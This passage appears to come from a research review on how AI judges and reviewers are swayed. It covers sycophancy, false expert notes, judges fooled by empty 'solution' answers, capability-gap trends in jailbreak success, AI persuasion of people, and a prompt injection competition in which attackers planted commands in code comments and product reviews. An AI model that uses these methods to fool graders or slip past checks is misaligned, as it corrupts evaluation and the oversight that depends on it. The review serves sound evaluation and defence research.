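Outside the leading closed models, the one-sided test gives less clear evidence that larger models are harder to sway. With thinking on, Qwen3 32B changed its verdict 93% of the time and Qwen3 8B 72% when they read the opposing argument without their earlier answer in the prompt. When the prompt included that answer, the larger model changed its verdict 69% of the time and the smaller one 78%. The set-up made an even bigger difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With its larger thinking budget, it changed its verdict in 11% of cases when the prompt left out its earlier decision and in 55% when the argument came as a user's reply to that decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy.

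### When the judge can check for itself

In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) asked four models to judge whether another AI agent had completed its task. The judges had tools to check the work directly, such as by running the code or opening the database. The researchers then gave them a note falsely stating that an expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. Even with the tools, the judges reversed up to 40% of their correct verdicts after seeing the note, depending on the model and the type of task.

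Capability did not predict how easily a judge was swayed. The two Claude judges, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, were about as susceptible as the two open models, Qwen3 235B and GPT-OSS 120B. In 67% to 75% of the Claude judges' harmful reversals, the judge investigated and stated the correct conclusion in its own words, but then deferred to the expert. The open models failed in more varied ways, including inventing evidence and stopping the investigation too early.

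In runs with more investigative steps, the Claude judges reversed correct verdicts more often, while the open models reversed them less often. The correlations are weak (0.12 to 0.27 in absolute value), and difficult tasks may cause both longer investigations and less certain verdicts, so this comparison doesn't show that investigating more makes a judge easier to sway.

The note moved verdicts most when Brown and colleagues put it in the judge's own instructions or in a closing message from the user, and about half as much when they put it in the record of the agent's work. A judge has some reason to trust its operator. The difference matters for anyone applying this result to students or paper authors, because people who submit work can't normally write in the judge's instructions or the user's message, though a careless colleague or a cheaper first-pass reviewer often can.

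### Agreement as a substitute for argument

A text can persuade a judge without any technique if the judge already agrees with it. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models to rate how persuasive a text was on a scale from 1 to 7. A one-sentence statement that bleach can cure COVID-19 scored 1. With the word "not" added, it scored 6, though it still offered no evidence. Human raters gave both sentences 1. Instructions to judge only the rhetoric did not remove the gap.

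Model size had no consistent effect on the average score gap between harmful claims and their negations. The gap rose from 1.05 points for Qwen 2.5 7B to 1.51 for the 32B version, but was nearly the same for Gemma 2 9B (1.86) and 27B (1.82). In 88% of the failures that Zahraei and colleagues analysed, the model noted the missing evidence but still gave a high score, often because the statement was generally accepted.

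A preference for true statements is useful in a fact-checker, so the models in the bleach example might only have answered a more sensible question than the one they were asked. To rule this out, Zahraei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 1,000 documents praising an invented person, about whom there were no facts to get right. After training, the model's rating of the bare statement that he was smart rose from 1 to 6, and its rating of one strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. Training on critical documents had the opposite effect. These were the most extreme cases, and the average shifts were between 1 and 2 points.

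The same bias affected essay grading. GPT-4o mini scored well-written essays 2.76 points lower when they reached a harmful conclusion, while Llama 3.1 8B scored them only 0.24 points lower. A teacher who uses a model to grade argumentative essays could easily test for this by submitting equally good essays on both sides of a question and comparing the marks.

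## When a weak reviewer does not budge, is it resisting?

A reviewer can have a very low false positive rate without judging anything. Imagine one reviewer that accepts 5% of all submissions at random, and another that accepts 95% of good submissions and 20% of bad ones. Someone submitting bad work would succeed four times as often with the second, so a test made up only of bad work would favour the first. But the subtraction already used for the code reviewers shows that the first does not discriminate at all:

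discrimination = share of good work accepted − share of bad work accepted

The random reviewer scores 0.05 − 0.05 = 0, and the discerning one scores 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. Statisticians call this measure Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect reviewer, 0 for one that guesses, and negative for one that accepts bad work more often than good. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser et al., 2025) recommends choosing AI judges by J because the gap a judge reports between two groups is the true gap multiplied by J. If 60% of one class's essays are good and 40% of another's are, the discerning reviewer accepts 65% and 50%, so it reports a gap of 15 points, which is 0.75 times the true 20. The random reviewer accepts 5% from each class and reports no gap.

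Ordinary accuracy can rank the random reviewer above the discerning one. If only 100 of 1,000 submissions are good, the random reviewer gives 860 correct verdicts and the discerning one gives 815. J also has a limitation, because it treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad.

### Rejecting empty answers without being able to grade

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* provides the clearest real example in its tests of empty answers. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a submission, and decided whether the submission's final answer matched the reference. The ten submissions were four blanks or punctuation marks and six short phrases that announce a solution without giving one. Zhao, Liu and colleagues tried them all on five question sets, from school arithmetic to competition maths and general knowledge.

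They also measured how well each judge graded real answers, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two graders for the agreement they would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa corrects the agreement rate between two graders for chance. If each grader accepts half of all answers, they would agree half the time by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.8. Two graders who each reject 95% of answers at random also agree about 90% of the time, but their kappa is 0.

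| Qwen2.5 judge | Kappa with GPT-4o | Accuracy on VerifyBench, a test of answer checking | Empty answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.10 | 55.2% | fewest of all |
| 1.5B | 0.83 | 84.0% | sharp rise |
| 3B | 0.81 | 88.4% | still high |
| 7B | 0.85 | 89.1% | 12.6% |
| 14B | 0.92 | 92.4% | low |
| 32B | 0.90 | 93.3% | rising again |
| 72B | 0.89 | 94.3% | 66.8% |

The 0.5B model has the lowest false positive rate in its family, but its kappa of 0.10 with GPT-4o suggests it could barely grade. Kappa measures agreement with another grader, not correctness, and GPT-4o itself accepted 14.6% of the empty answers. However, five of the researchers also graded 500 of the real answers by hand, and the 0.5B model's kappa with them was also 0.10.

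The 72B model has the opposite profile. It is excellent at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it accepted two thirds of the submissions that contained no answer. A test that used only empty answers would rank the two models in the wrong order for almost any practical purpose, and one that used only ordinary answers would miss this serious fault.

Other families don't follow the same curve. Llama 3 8B accepted 76.9% of the empty answers and the 70B version 80.6%. Among closed models, OpenAI's o1 accepted 6.0% and Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4%, though Claude's rate ranged from 0.7% on one general-knowledge set to 28.2% on competition maths.

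Weak models can also look safe against jailbreaks because they cannot understand the request or carry it out. Some early Llama models looked safe because they refused many harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

### Why did the largest judges accept more?

Zhao, Liu and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 0.5B model compares surface text and rejects an answer whenever the strings obviously differ. In their account, the 1.5B and 3B models detect loose similarity in meaning but can't check details, so they accept too many answers. The 7B and 14B models can compare answers properly. The 32B and 72B models may solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own answer instead of the submission. In terms of reception and yielding, the smallest model fails at reception, while the largest can process the texts but grades the wrong one.

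The idea about the largest models came from watching Claude 4, which sometimes did this. The researchers rarely saw it in other models, so they tested it indirectly by removing the question from the prompt, which left the model nothing to solve. In a separate test, they asked judges to reason step by step and took a majority vote over five attempts. The table shows the share of empty answers the judges accepted.

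| Questions | 72B, standard | 72B, no question | 72B, steps and voting | 7B, standard | 7B, no question | 7B, steps and voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject | 51.4% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 9.0% | 0.2% | 34.6% |
| Open-ended reasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% | 34.5% | 15.2% | 2.3% | 23.9% |
| School arithmetic | 87.6% | 0.0% | 95.5% | 12.8% | 0.7% | 87.6% |
| MATH (high-school maths) | 78.7% | 2.8% | 81.0% | 22.1% | 6.1% | 51.6% |
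| Competition maths | 54.0% | 0.0% | 38.1% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Average | 66.8% | 11.6% | 50.9% | 12.6% | 1.9% | 40.4% |

Removing the question nearly eliminated the problem in maths. This supports the explanation less than it appears to, because the change also helped the 7B model, which supposedly wasn't solving the questions. The researchers also report only false positives for this change, so a judge without the question may simply reject more answers overall. They recommend the change for maths but caution that a judge often needs the question to assess an open-ended answer.

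I find the step-by-step results more telling, although the researchers present them only as a warning. If a judge solves the problem itself and compares its own answer with the reference, it will find a match whenever it solves the problem correctly, so it should accept empty answers most often on easy questions. With step-by-step reasoning and voting, the 7B model accepted 87.6% of empty answers on school arithmetic, 51.6% on high-school maths and 4.2% on competition maths. The 72B model's rates fall in the same order. If this reading is right, asking the 7B model to reason enabled it to make the same mistake as the larger model.

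Steps and voting changed together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Voting can't correct a judge that is usually wrong. If each of five independent attempts has a 70% chance of accepting an empty answer, the majority accepts it 84% of the time.

Another study also found a much higher rate for the 7B model. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested seven judges on 471 maths problems with 14 kinds of worthless answer. Under its judging prompt, Qwen2.5 7B accepted one solution-announcing phrase on 86% of problems. When Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested the same model with the same phrase, it accepted the phrase at most 24.2% of the time on any of their sets. The dip in the middle of the Qwen curve is therefore a poor reason to choose a mid-sized judge.

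### Judges trained to reject emptiness

Zhao, Liu and colleagues then removed the fault through training. They added 20,000 graded answers to an existing collection of 160,000. To make the new answers, they had GPT-4o mini solve problems step by step, kept only the first sentence of each solution, and labelled it wrong, because a first sentence usually restates the task without solving anything. None of the ten test submissions appeared in the training data.

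The retrained 7B judge accepted 0.1% of the empty answers on average and 2.9% in the worst case, and the 32B one accepted 0.8% and 5.4%. Neither did this by rejecting everything. The 7B judge's agreement with human graders (kappa) rose from 0.80 to 0.90, and its accuracy on VerifyBench rose from 89.1% to 94.5%.

Most of the gain, though, came from training on the original 160,000 answers, before the new examples were added. An earlier judge, built from the same 7B model and trained only on those answers, accepted 1.1% of empty answers on average and 11.5% in the worst case. Qwen2.5 72B, which accepted two thirds of the empty answers itself, had labeled the training data. Its verdicts on real answers were good enough to train a smaller judge that rarely accepted empty ones.

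Even a 0.5B model can learn to check answers properly. In the audit by Lyu and colleagues, a small specialised judge called xVerify accepted each kind of worthless answer on at most 0.4% of problems. The six judges tested for accuracy on ordinary answers, including xVerify, had a balanced accuracy of 0.93 to 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing. xVerify's low false positive rate therefore reflects real checking, unlike that of the untrained 0.5B model. Newer general models do better too. Qwen3.8 27B, released in 2026, accepted each of the 14 kinds of worthless answer on at most 1.5% of problems.

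### Staying put under pushback

The same subtraction works when someone challenges a verdict, because a good reviewer should change its answer more often when it was wrong than when it was right. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), the most persuasive style of rebuttal, a casual and confident assertion, got models to change their answers 84.5% of the time, but they changed wrong answers only 17.1 percentage points more often than right ones.

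*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) shows how this affects small models. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, a user then expressed doubt without giving a reason, and the model could write a reply of limited length before giving its final answer.

| Model and reply limit | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Difference in points | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
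| Qwen3 1.7B, 96 tokens | 3.9% | 3.3% | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B, 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | +3.9 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | +8.8 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3 4B, 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +29.6 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +30.5 | +3.8 |

With short replies, the smallest model gave up the fewest right answers, so it would rank as the most robust on a test of sycophancy. But it also hardly ever corrected its wrong answers.

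The 8B model discriminated better with short replies and still lost more accuracy, because it began with more right answers to lose. If a is the share of answers that are right at first, c the share of wrong answers corrected and k the share of right answers abandoned, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

A challenge improves accuracy only when the model's starting accuracy is below c / (c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers it corrects and k is the share of right answers it abandons. For the 8B model, which started at 70%, that threshold was about 63% with short replies, so the challenge hurt. With long replies the threshold rose to about 77%, and the challenge helped. Lee reports no long-reply run for the 1.7B model, so its tendency to keep its answers may partly reflect the limit on reply length. OLMo-2 7B, an open model from another family, never changed an answer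 when it had to respond immediately. When allowed a full reply, it abandoned 19.7% of its right answers and corrected 33.7% of its wrong ones.

Weak models can also seem to resist arguments because a bare assertion has already persuaded them. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models over three rounds of persuasion. Repeating a wrong answer without any argument made GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini abandon 32.2% of their right answers on average, and adding a logical argument raised this to 40.3%. For seven open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the figures were 76.0% with repetition alone and 73.4% with a logical argument. Tan and colleagues suggest that the small models couldn't process the arguments. That is plausible, but there was also less room for an argument to add to the effect of repetition.

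A model that doesn't understand a problem can also look too compliant. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gave models a student's correct solution to a statics problem (on forces in structures at rest) along with the student's claim that it was wrong. The share of solutions they confirmed ranged from 46.5% to 98.5%. Some models rejected correct work because they couldn't solve the problem, so the raw score overstates sycophancy in weak models.

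### Reviewers that cannot be corrected

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* trained Llama 3.1 70B on conversations in which two small models discussed trivia questions, and some of the resulting models lost the ability to accept corrections. The researchers scored each possible reply in the conversations by how many right answers it eventually led to. They trained the models to resist bad arguments, to accept good ones, or to do both in equal measure.

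Before training, the model kept 54.5% of its right answers against a bad argument and accepted 61.5% of good corrections. After training only to resist, it accepted 13.7% of good corrections and kept 50.7% of its right answers, so it became harder to correct but no more reliable. In some training runs it learned to refuse to answer. Balanced training raised the two figures to 80.4% and 68.7%, and overall accuracy from 58.0% to 74.6%. The 8B version also improved, from 43.2% to 61.0%.

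For the 8B version of the balanced model, the probabilities it gave its current answer and the alternative were enough to predict 95.9% of its decisions about whether to change its mind. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. Comparing probabilities this way is sensible for a model with some knowledge of the subject, but it does little to help a reviewer that finds both answers equally plausible.

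Later experiments are less encouraging. Tan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B similar training and tested it on professional exam questions and questions about safe behaviour.

| Model | Questions | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | Exam | 98.7% | 96.6% | 2.1 |
| Trained only to resist | Exam | 14.4% | 6.6% | 7.8 |
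| Balanced training | Exam | 89.4% | 73.5% | 15.9 |
| GPT-4o | Exam | 85.3% | 51.1% | 34.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | Safety | 71.7% | 94.2% | −22.5 |
| Trained only to resist | Safety | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.5 |
| Balanced training | Safety | 70.3% | 14.0% | 56.3 |

On safety questions, the model trained only to resist behaved almost exactly like the random reviewer from the start of this section, with persuasion rates near zero and no discrimination. Balanced training worked well on these questions. On exam questions, the model given balanced training still abandoned nearly three quarters of its right answers, perhaps because it lacked the knowledge to defend them. It had answered only 37% correctly to begin with.

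On the exam questions, the small Llama accepted nearly every correction because it accepted nearly everything. GPT-4o accepted fewer, but the last column shows that it was much better at telling good corrections from bad. This counts against Tan and colleagues' conclusion, based on GPT-4o's lower acceptance rate, that capable models risk becoming stubborn. Their worry is more justified on safety questions, where GPT-4o accepted only 26.3% of sound corrections.

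Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, distinguished pressure without evidence from real evidence, such as an encyclopedia passage containing the answer. They trained four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on each of four datasets. Training the models to resist pressure reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations, but in 9 of those 12 it also made the model worse at using evidence. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.1 8B gave in to pressure 32.9 points less often but used the evidence about 50 points less often. Training models both to resist pressure and to use evidence still fell short in 7 of the 16 combinations.

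Frontier models show a similar pattern without any special training. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook or an expert, the rates were 27% and 98%. These rates average over right and wrong suggestions, which were equally common, so they show that Opus 5 is harder to persuade but not that it is better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

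Some methods change a model's internal activity directly instead of retraining it. Lee found a setting that cut the rate at which Qwen3 4B abandoned right answers from 6.1% to zero, but the rate at which it corrected wrong answers also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy stayed the same. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports that a similar intervention made a model less likely to agree with true statements.

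The cause of stubbornness is still unclear. *Feedback Friction* (2025) examined models that kept rejecting correct feedback over repeated attempts. The complexity of the reasoning explained little of this behavior, and different models rejected feedback on different questions.

Lee's results suggest that cutting replies short causes part of the trade-off. With short replies, the internal signals that predicted when a model would correct a wrong answer also helped predict when it would abandon a right one. With full replies they did not, and self-correction usually became the larger effect. Lee tested only models of up to 8 billion parameters, with a single challenge that contained no argument. Still, letting a small reviewer finish its reasoning is much easier than training it to stand firm, so it makes sense to try that first.

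## How much depends on the gap between persuader and reviewer?

A reviewer that resists one persuader may still give in to a better one. Most of the size comparisons so far used a stock sentence or a scripted user as the persuader and varied only the reviewer. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) varied both. It tested more than 600 pairings of language models, in each of which an attacker tried to jailbreak one of 29 targets. In this report's terms, the attacker is the persuader, and the target is a gatekeeper that decides whether to comply with a request.

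More capable models were better attackers, but success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Success also correlated with the attacker's scores on social science questions especially, which suggests that knowing about people helps a model manipulate other models.

### Measuring the gap

Panfilov and colleagues measured capability by the share of questions a model gets right on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam. *MMLU-Pro* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, reports that it has 12,032 questions in 14 disciplines. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) explains that its makers filtered out the easy factual questions and raised the number of options from four to ten. The extra options make lucky guesses rarer. A model that knows a third of the answers and guesses the rest would score about 50% with four options but 40% with ten.

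The researchers converted each score p, written as a fraction, to a **logit**, the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1, or a logit of 1.39. A score of 0.50 has a logit of zero, and lower scores have negative logits. Converting scores to logits enlarges differences near the top of the scale. Going from 0.50 to 0.60 adds 0.41 to the logit, while going from 0.85 to 0.95 adds 1.21. That is reasonable, because the first step removes a fifth of a model's errors and the second removes two thirds.

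The **capability gap** is the difference between the two logits:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

Panfilov and colleagues fitted a separate line for each target. The median fit was:

logit(success) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

Take an attacker that scores 0.62, which is a logit of 0.49, and set it against three targets.

| Target's score | Target's logit | Gap | 1.73 × gap − 0.79 | Predicted success |
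|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −0.41 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 68% |
| 0.62 | 0.49 | 0 | −0.79 | 31% |
| 0.85 | 1.73 | −1.25 | −2.94 | 5% |

The fifth column applies the inverse logit to the fourth, converting each value x to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−x). The slope of 1.73 means that doubling the attacker's odds of answering a question correctly multiplies its odds of a successful jailbreak by about 3.3. The intercept of −0.79 means that an attacker succeeds 31% of the time against an equally capable target. An attacker would need to score about 0.72 to have an even chance against the target that scored 0.62.

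These rates take the best of up to 25 attempts, so they overstate the risk from a single attempt. If every attempt had the same independent chance of working, 68%, 31% and 5% would correspond to about 4.5%, 1.5% and 0.2% per attempt. The real chances vary because some requests are easier to get past a target than others, but a grader that reads each submission once is much safer than a filter that lets users retry repeatedly.

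The formula also implies that a reviewer nobody upgrades becomes easier to persuade as attackers improve. If attackers improve from 0.62 to 0.80 while the target stays at 0.62, predicted success rises from 31% to 68%. Replacing the target with one that also scores 0.80 brings predicted success back to 31%. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that increasingly capable open models put existing systems at greater risk. They also expect attackers with fixed ability, such as people, to become ineffective against future models.

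That second prediction may be too optimistic for other kinds of attack, since participants in the prompt injection competition sometimes succeeded against even the most resistant model.

### How far to trust the line

Panfilov and colleagues first posted their work as *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025). In February 2026 they changed "laws" to "trends", which describes the evidence better.

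One reason for caution is that the evidence about targets is thinner than 600 pairings suggests. For a single target, the formula can be rearranged as:

logit(success) = 1.73 × logit(attacker's score) + [−0.79 − 1.73 × logit(target's score)]

The part in square brackets is the same for every attacker a target faces. Each target's line therefore shows that better attackers succeed more often, but it would fit just as well without any measure of the target's capability. To learn whether capability protects a target, the researchers have to compare lines across targets, and there are only 29 targets.

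Four early Llama models were much harder to jailbreak than their low scores predict, and some early Llama models also refused many harmless requests. A model like that has a lower intercept. If a target scores 0.40 but has an intercept of −3 instead of −0.79, the attacker scoring 0.62 would succeed 19% of the time, not 68%. The median line predicts a rate that low only for a target scoring about 0.71, so someone who knew only the success rate would greatly overestimate this model's capability. Knowing only its score would lead them to greatly underestimate its resistance.

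This points to a more general objection, that MMLU-Pro is a poor proxy for defence. It tests knowledge and reasoning, and a model can know a lot of chemistry without having learned which chemistry questions to refuse. The objection is weaker for a grader judging a false argument, because the knowledge that earns it a high score may also help it find the false step. But this is an argument by analogy, since Panfilov and colleagues tested jailbreaks, not grading.

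The line is also implausible for very weak targets. A model that guesses at random on MMLU-Pro scores about 0.10, and the formula predicts that an attacker scoring 0.62 would succeed against it 98% of the time. The formula doesn't account for models too weak to follow a request. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) illustrates this problem with persuasive jailbreaks in several Indian languages. The open models it tested were more vulnerable in English and Hindi, in which they were more fluent. Lower success rates in some other languages often reflected poor command of the language, not better safety training. Here the same model is easier to persuade in languages it understands better, which is the rising half of McGuire's hump.

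The formula is least reliable for comparing the most capable models, because small measurement errors in their scores can change its predictions considerably. For two models that score 0.90 and 0.92, the gap is 0.24, enough to raise predicted success from 31% to 41%. A few flawed questions or a change in the prompt can produce a two-point difference in scores.

Another objection is that a developer could train a weak model specifically to attack. Its MMLU-Pro score would barely change, so the gap would make it look harmless. How serious this is depends on whether persuasive skill comes mainly from general capability or from training, and most research on that question uses people as the audience.

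### Persuading people: size against training

Increasing a model's size soon stops making its single written messages more persuasive. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 720 messages, written by 24 models on 10 US political issues, in a randomized survey of 25,982 people. The leading models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. After the researchers adjusted for whether a message was coherent and stayed on topic, the link between size and persuasion shrank toward zero and was no longer statistically significant.

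The smallest models may therefore have done worse because some of their messages were incoherent or irrelevant, not because their arguments were weaker. The leading models already wrote coherent, relevant messages almost every time, so they had little room to improve on this.

Conversation helps a persuader by letting it answer objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive conversations averaged nine minutes. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message.

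The experiments also separated the effects of scale and post-training. Scale here means the amount of computation used in the initial training, and post-training is the further training developers give a model after it has learned to predict text.

| Change to the persuader | Effect on people's opinions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computation, all models | +1.59 |
| Ten times the computation, open models with identical post-training | +1.83 |
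| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.50 |
| A reward model picks each reply (Llama 3.1 8B and 405B) | +2.32 |
| Fine-tuning on successful conversations (same two models) | +0.26, not significant |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | +2.29 |
| Information about the person | +0.43 |

If persuasiveness rises by 1.59 points with each tenfold increase in computation, a developer would need about 160 times the computation to match the improvement between the two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers believe are the same size. This is a long extrapolation, so the figure is only a rough guide. Among models that had only their companies' own post-training, the researchers found no reliable effect of scale. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both probably much larger.

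The best evidence that a weak persuader can become a strong one comes from the reward model, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several universities tested in their experiments. It predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's mind most, and the persuader sent that reply. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to 9, at least as large as the older GPT-4o's. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* highlights this result as a case of a small open model matching much larger ones.

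But the reward model was a version of GPT-4o, fine-tuned on 56,283 conversations. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the replies and the reward model chose among them, so the full system was larger and more capable than its name suggests. The example still supports the objection to Panfilov and colleagues' measure, because an MMLU-Pro score for Llama 3.1 8B would not measure the help it got from the reward model.

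The changes that made a persuader more effective also tended to make it produce more checkable claims. Each extra claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 such claims per conversation, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. False claims don't appear to explain the persuasion, since telling Llama 3.1 405B to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. AISI suggests that a model that keeps adding facts eventually runs out of reliable ones.

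A person can't look up 25 claims in nine minutes, but an AI reviewer with a search tool could check many of them. An AI reviewer that answers immediately might do worse than a person, since even blank padding swayed one small model.

Comparisons between studies are less informative. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference in persuasiveness between GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 models. But it included only five studies of GPT-3, four of GPT-4 and three of Claude 3, so it could have missed even a fairly large difference.

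### Persuading a fixed model

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) ran the corresponding test with a model as the audience. Seven persuaders each argued for claims from earlier collections of human debates and arguments, and Llama 3.1 8B rated its agreement from 1 to 7. The table shows the average change in its rating toward the persuader's side over 475 cases.

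| Persuader | After one message | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |

Cheng and You conclude that persuasive ability improves with size, but the closest thing to a size comparison in the table gives little support for that. Llama 3.3 70B has almost nine times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B and gained only 0.02 more after three rounds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 made the large improvements, but they differ from the Llama models in training as well as size.

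The number of rounds has a clearer effect. The strongest persuader beat the weakest by only 0.22 points with one message, but by 1.04 with three rounds. This may help explain why the persuader's strength had so little effect in the pairwise tests by Zhao, Li and colleagues, where the persuader sent a single argument. A strong persuader may have less chance to use its advantage on a reviewer that reads a submission once than on one that allows appeals.

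Cheng and You then used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.2 3B as a persuader. In each training episode, it argued with Llama 3.1 8B and received a reward based on how far it moved that model's rating. The next table gives the results of three-round conversations with three reviewers, two of which the persuader had not trained against.

| Reviewer | Llama 3.2 3B, untrained | Llama 3.2 3B, trained | DeepSeek-R1 |
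|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.21 | 0.38 | 1.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.81 |

Training brought the 3B model close to Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 0.44 against the same reviewer, and this time no larger model was choosing the 3B model's replies. So the objection holds for models as well as people, since a weak model can learn to persuade, and some of what it learns works on reviewers it was not trained against. But it was still far less persuasive than DeepSeek-R1 when the reviewer was Llama 3.1 8B, so training did not make up for the whole difference in capability.

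The choice of reviewer mattered at least as much. The untrained 3B model moved Mistral 7B further than DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama 3.1 8B, although the capability gap was far larger in the second case. All three reviewers have 7 or 8 billion parameters, yet a single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama by 0.23 points and Mistral by 1.48. Some of this difference may come from the reviewers' starting positions, because a model that begins strongly opposed to a claim has more room to move toward it. The claims were also debatable, so a large shift isn't necessarily a mistake.

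### A limit on what any persuader can do

Cheng and You based their experiment on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory that Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. The persuader commits to a rule for what it will reveal in each situation. The receiver knows the rule and updates its beliefs correctly. Under these assumptions, persuasion has a limit that no amount of skill can overcome, because the receiver's beliefs after hearing the message must, on average, equal its prior belief.

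Suppose a share m of submissions are good and a reviewer accepts any submission that it thinks is good with probability T or more. If m is less than T, then:

share accepted ≤ m / T

With 30 good submissions in 100 and a threshold of 50% confidence, even a perfect persuader can get at most 60 accepted, which would be all 30 good ones and 30 of the 70 bad ones. At 80%, the limit drops to 37.5, of which 7.5 are bad. Against such a reviewer, a wider capability gap eventually stops helping the persuader, and the reviewer's threshold determines how much bad work gets through. A high threshold also turns away good work that arrives with weaker evidence.

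Cheng and You acknowledge that language models are not ideal receivers. An ideal receiver would know that the persuader chooses which facts to show, treat a missing fact as a warning, and ignore blank padding. Where a model falls short of this, a more capable persuader can exploit the weakness to exceed the theoretical limit, unless something else, such as an opposing debater, compensates for it.

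## Does training matter more than capability?

Panfilov and colleagues use a model's exam score to predict how well it resists jailbreaks, but four early Llama models resisted far better than predicted. Evidently, a developer's training choices sometimes outweigh general ability. Hidden instructions are a good test of how often this happens, because a reviewer doesn't need to know any chemistry or law to ignore a command inside a submission. It only has to treat the submission as material to judge, and developers can train it to do that directly.

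### A public competition

The largest public comparison is the prompt injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran it and designed the scenarios with the UK's AI Security Institute and several developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and the success rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model.

Each of the 41 scenarios put a model partway through a job. In 18 of them it used tools such as email, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a computer through screenshots. Participants planted their text in places such as a code comment or a product review. They could see the whole conversation and knew which action they needed to trigger, but the platform hid the models' names. In most scenarios a program checked whether the model had taken the action, and a language model checked whether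 the final reply concealed it.

Real attackers rarely know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single message, but a later result contradicts that. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained purely to attack other models. It successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios copied from the competition, while human participants succeeded in 13%. The competition therefore measured how well people did in three weeks, and a stronger attacker can do much better.

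### What 13 models can show

Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on the GPQA Diamond science questions. The correlation was −0.31, so attacks tended to succeed slightly less often against more capable models. A straight line fitted to the scores accounts for about a tenth of the variation in success rates. The p-value was 0.3, meaning that if capability and resistance were unrelated, a sample of 13 models would show a correlation at least this strong about 30% of the time.

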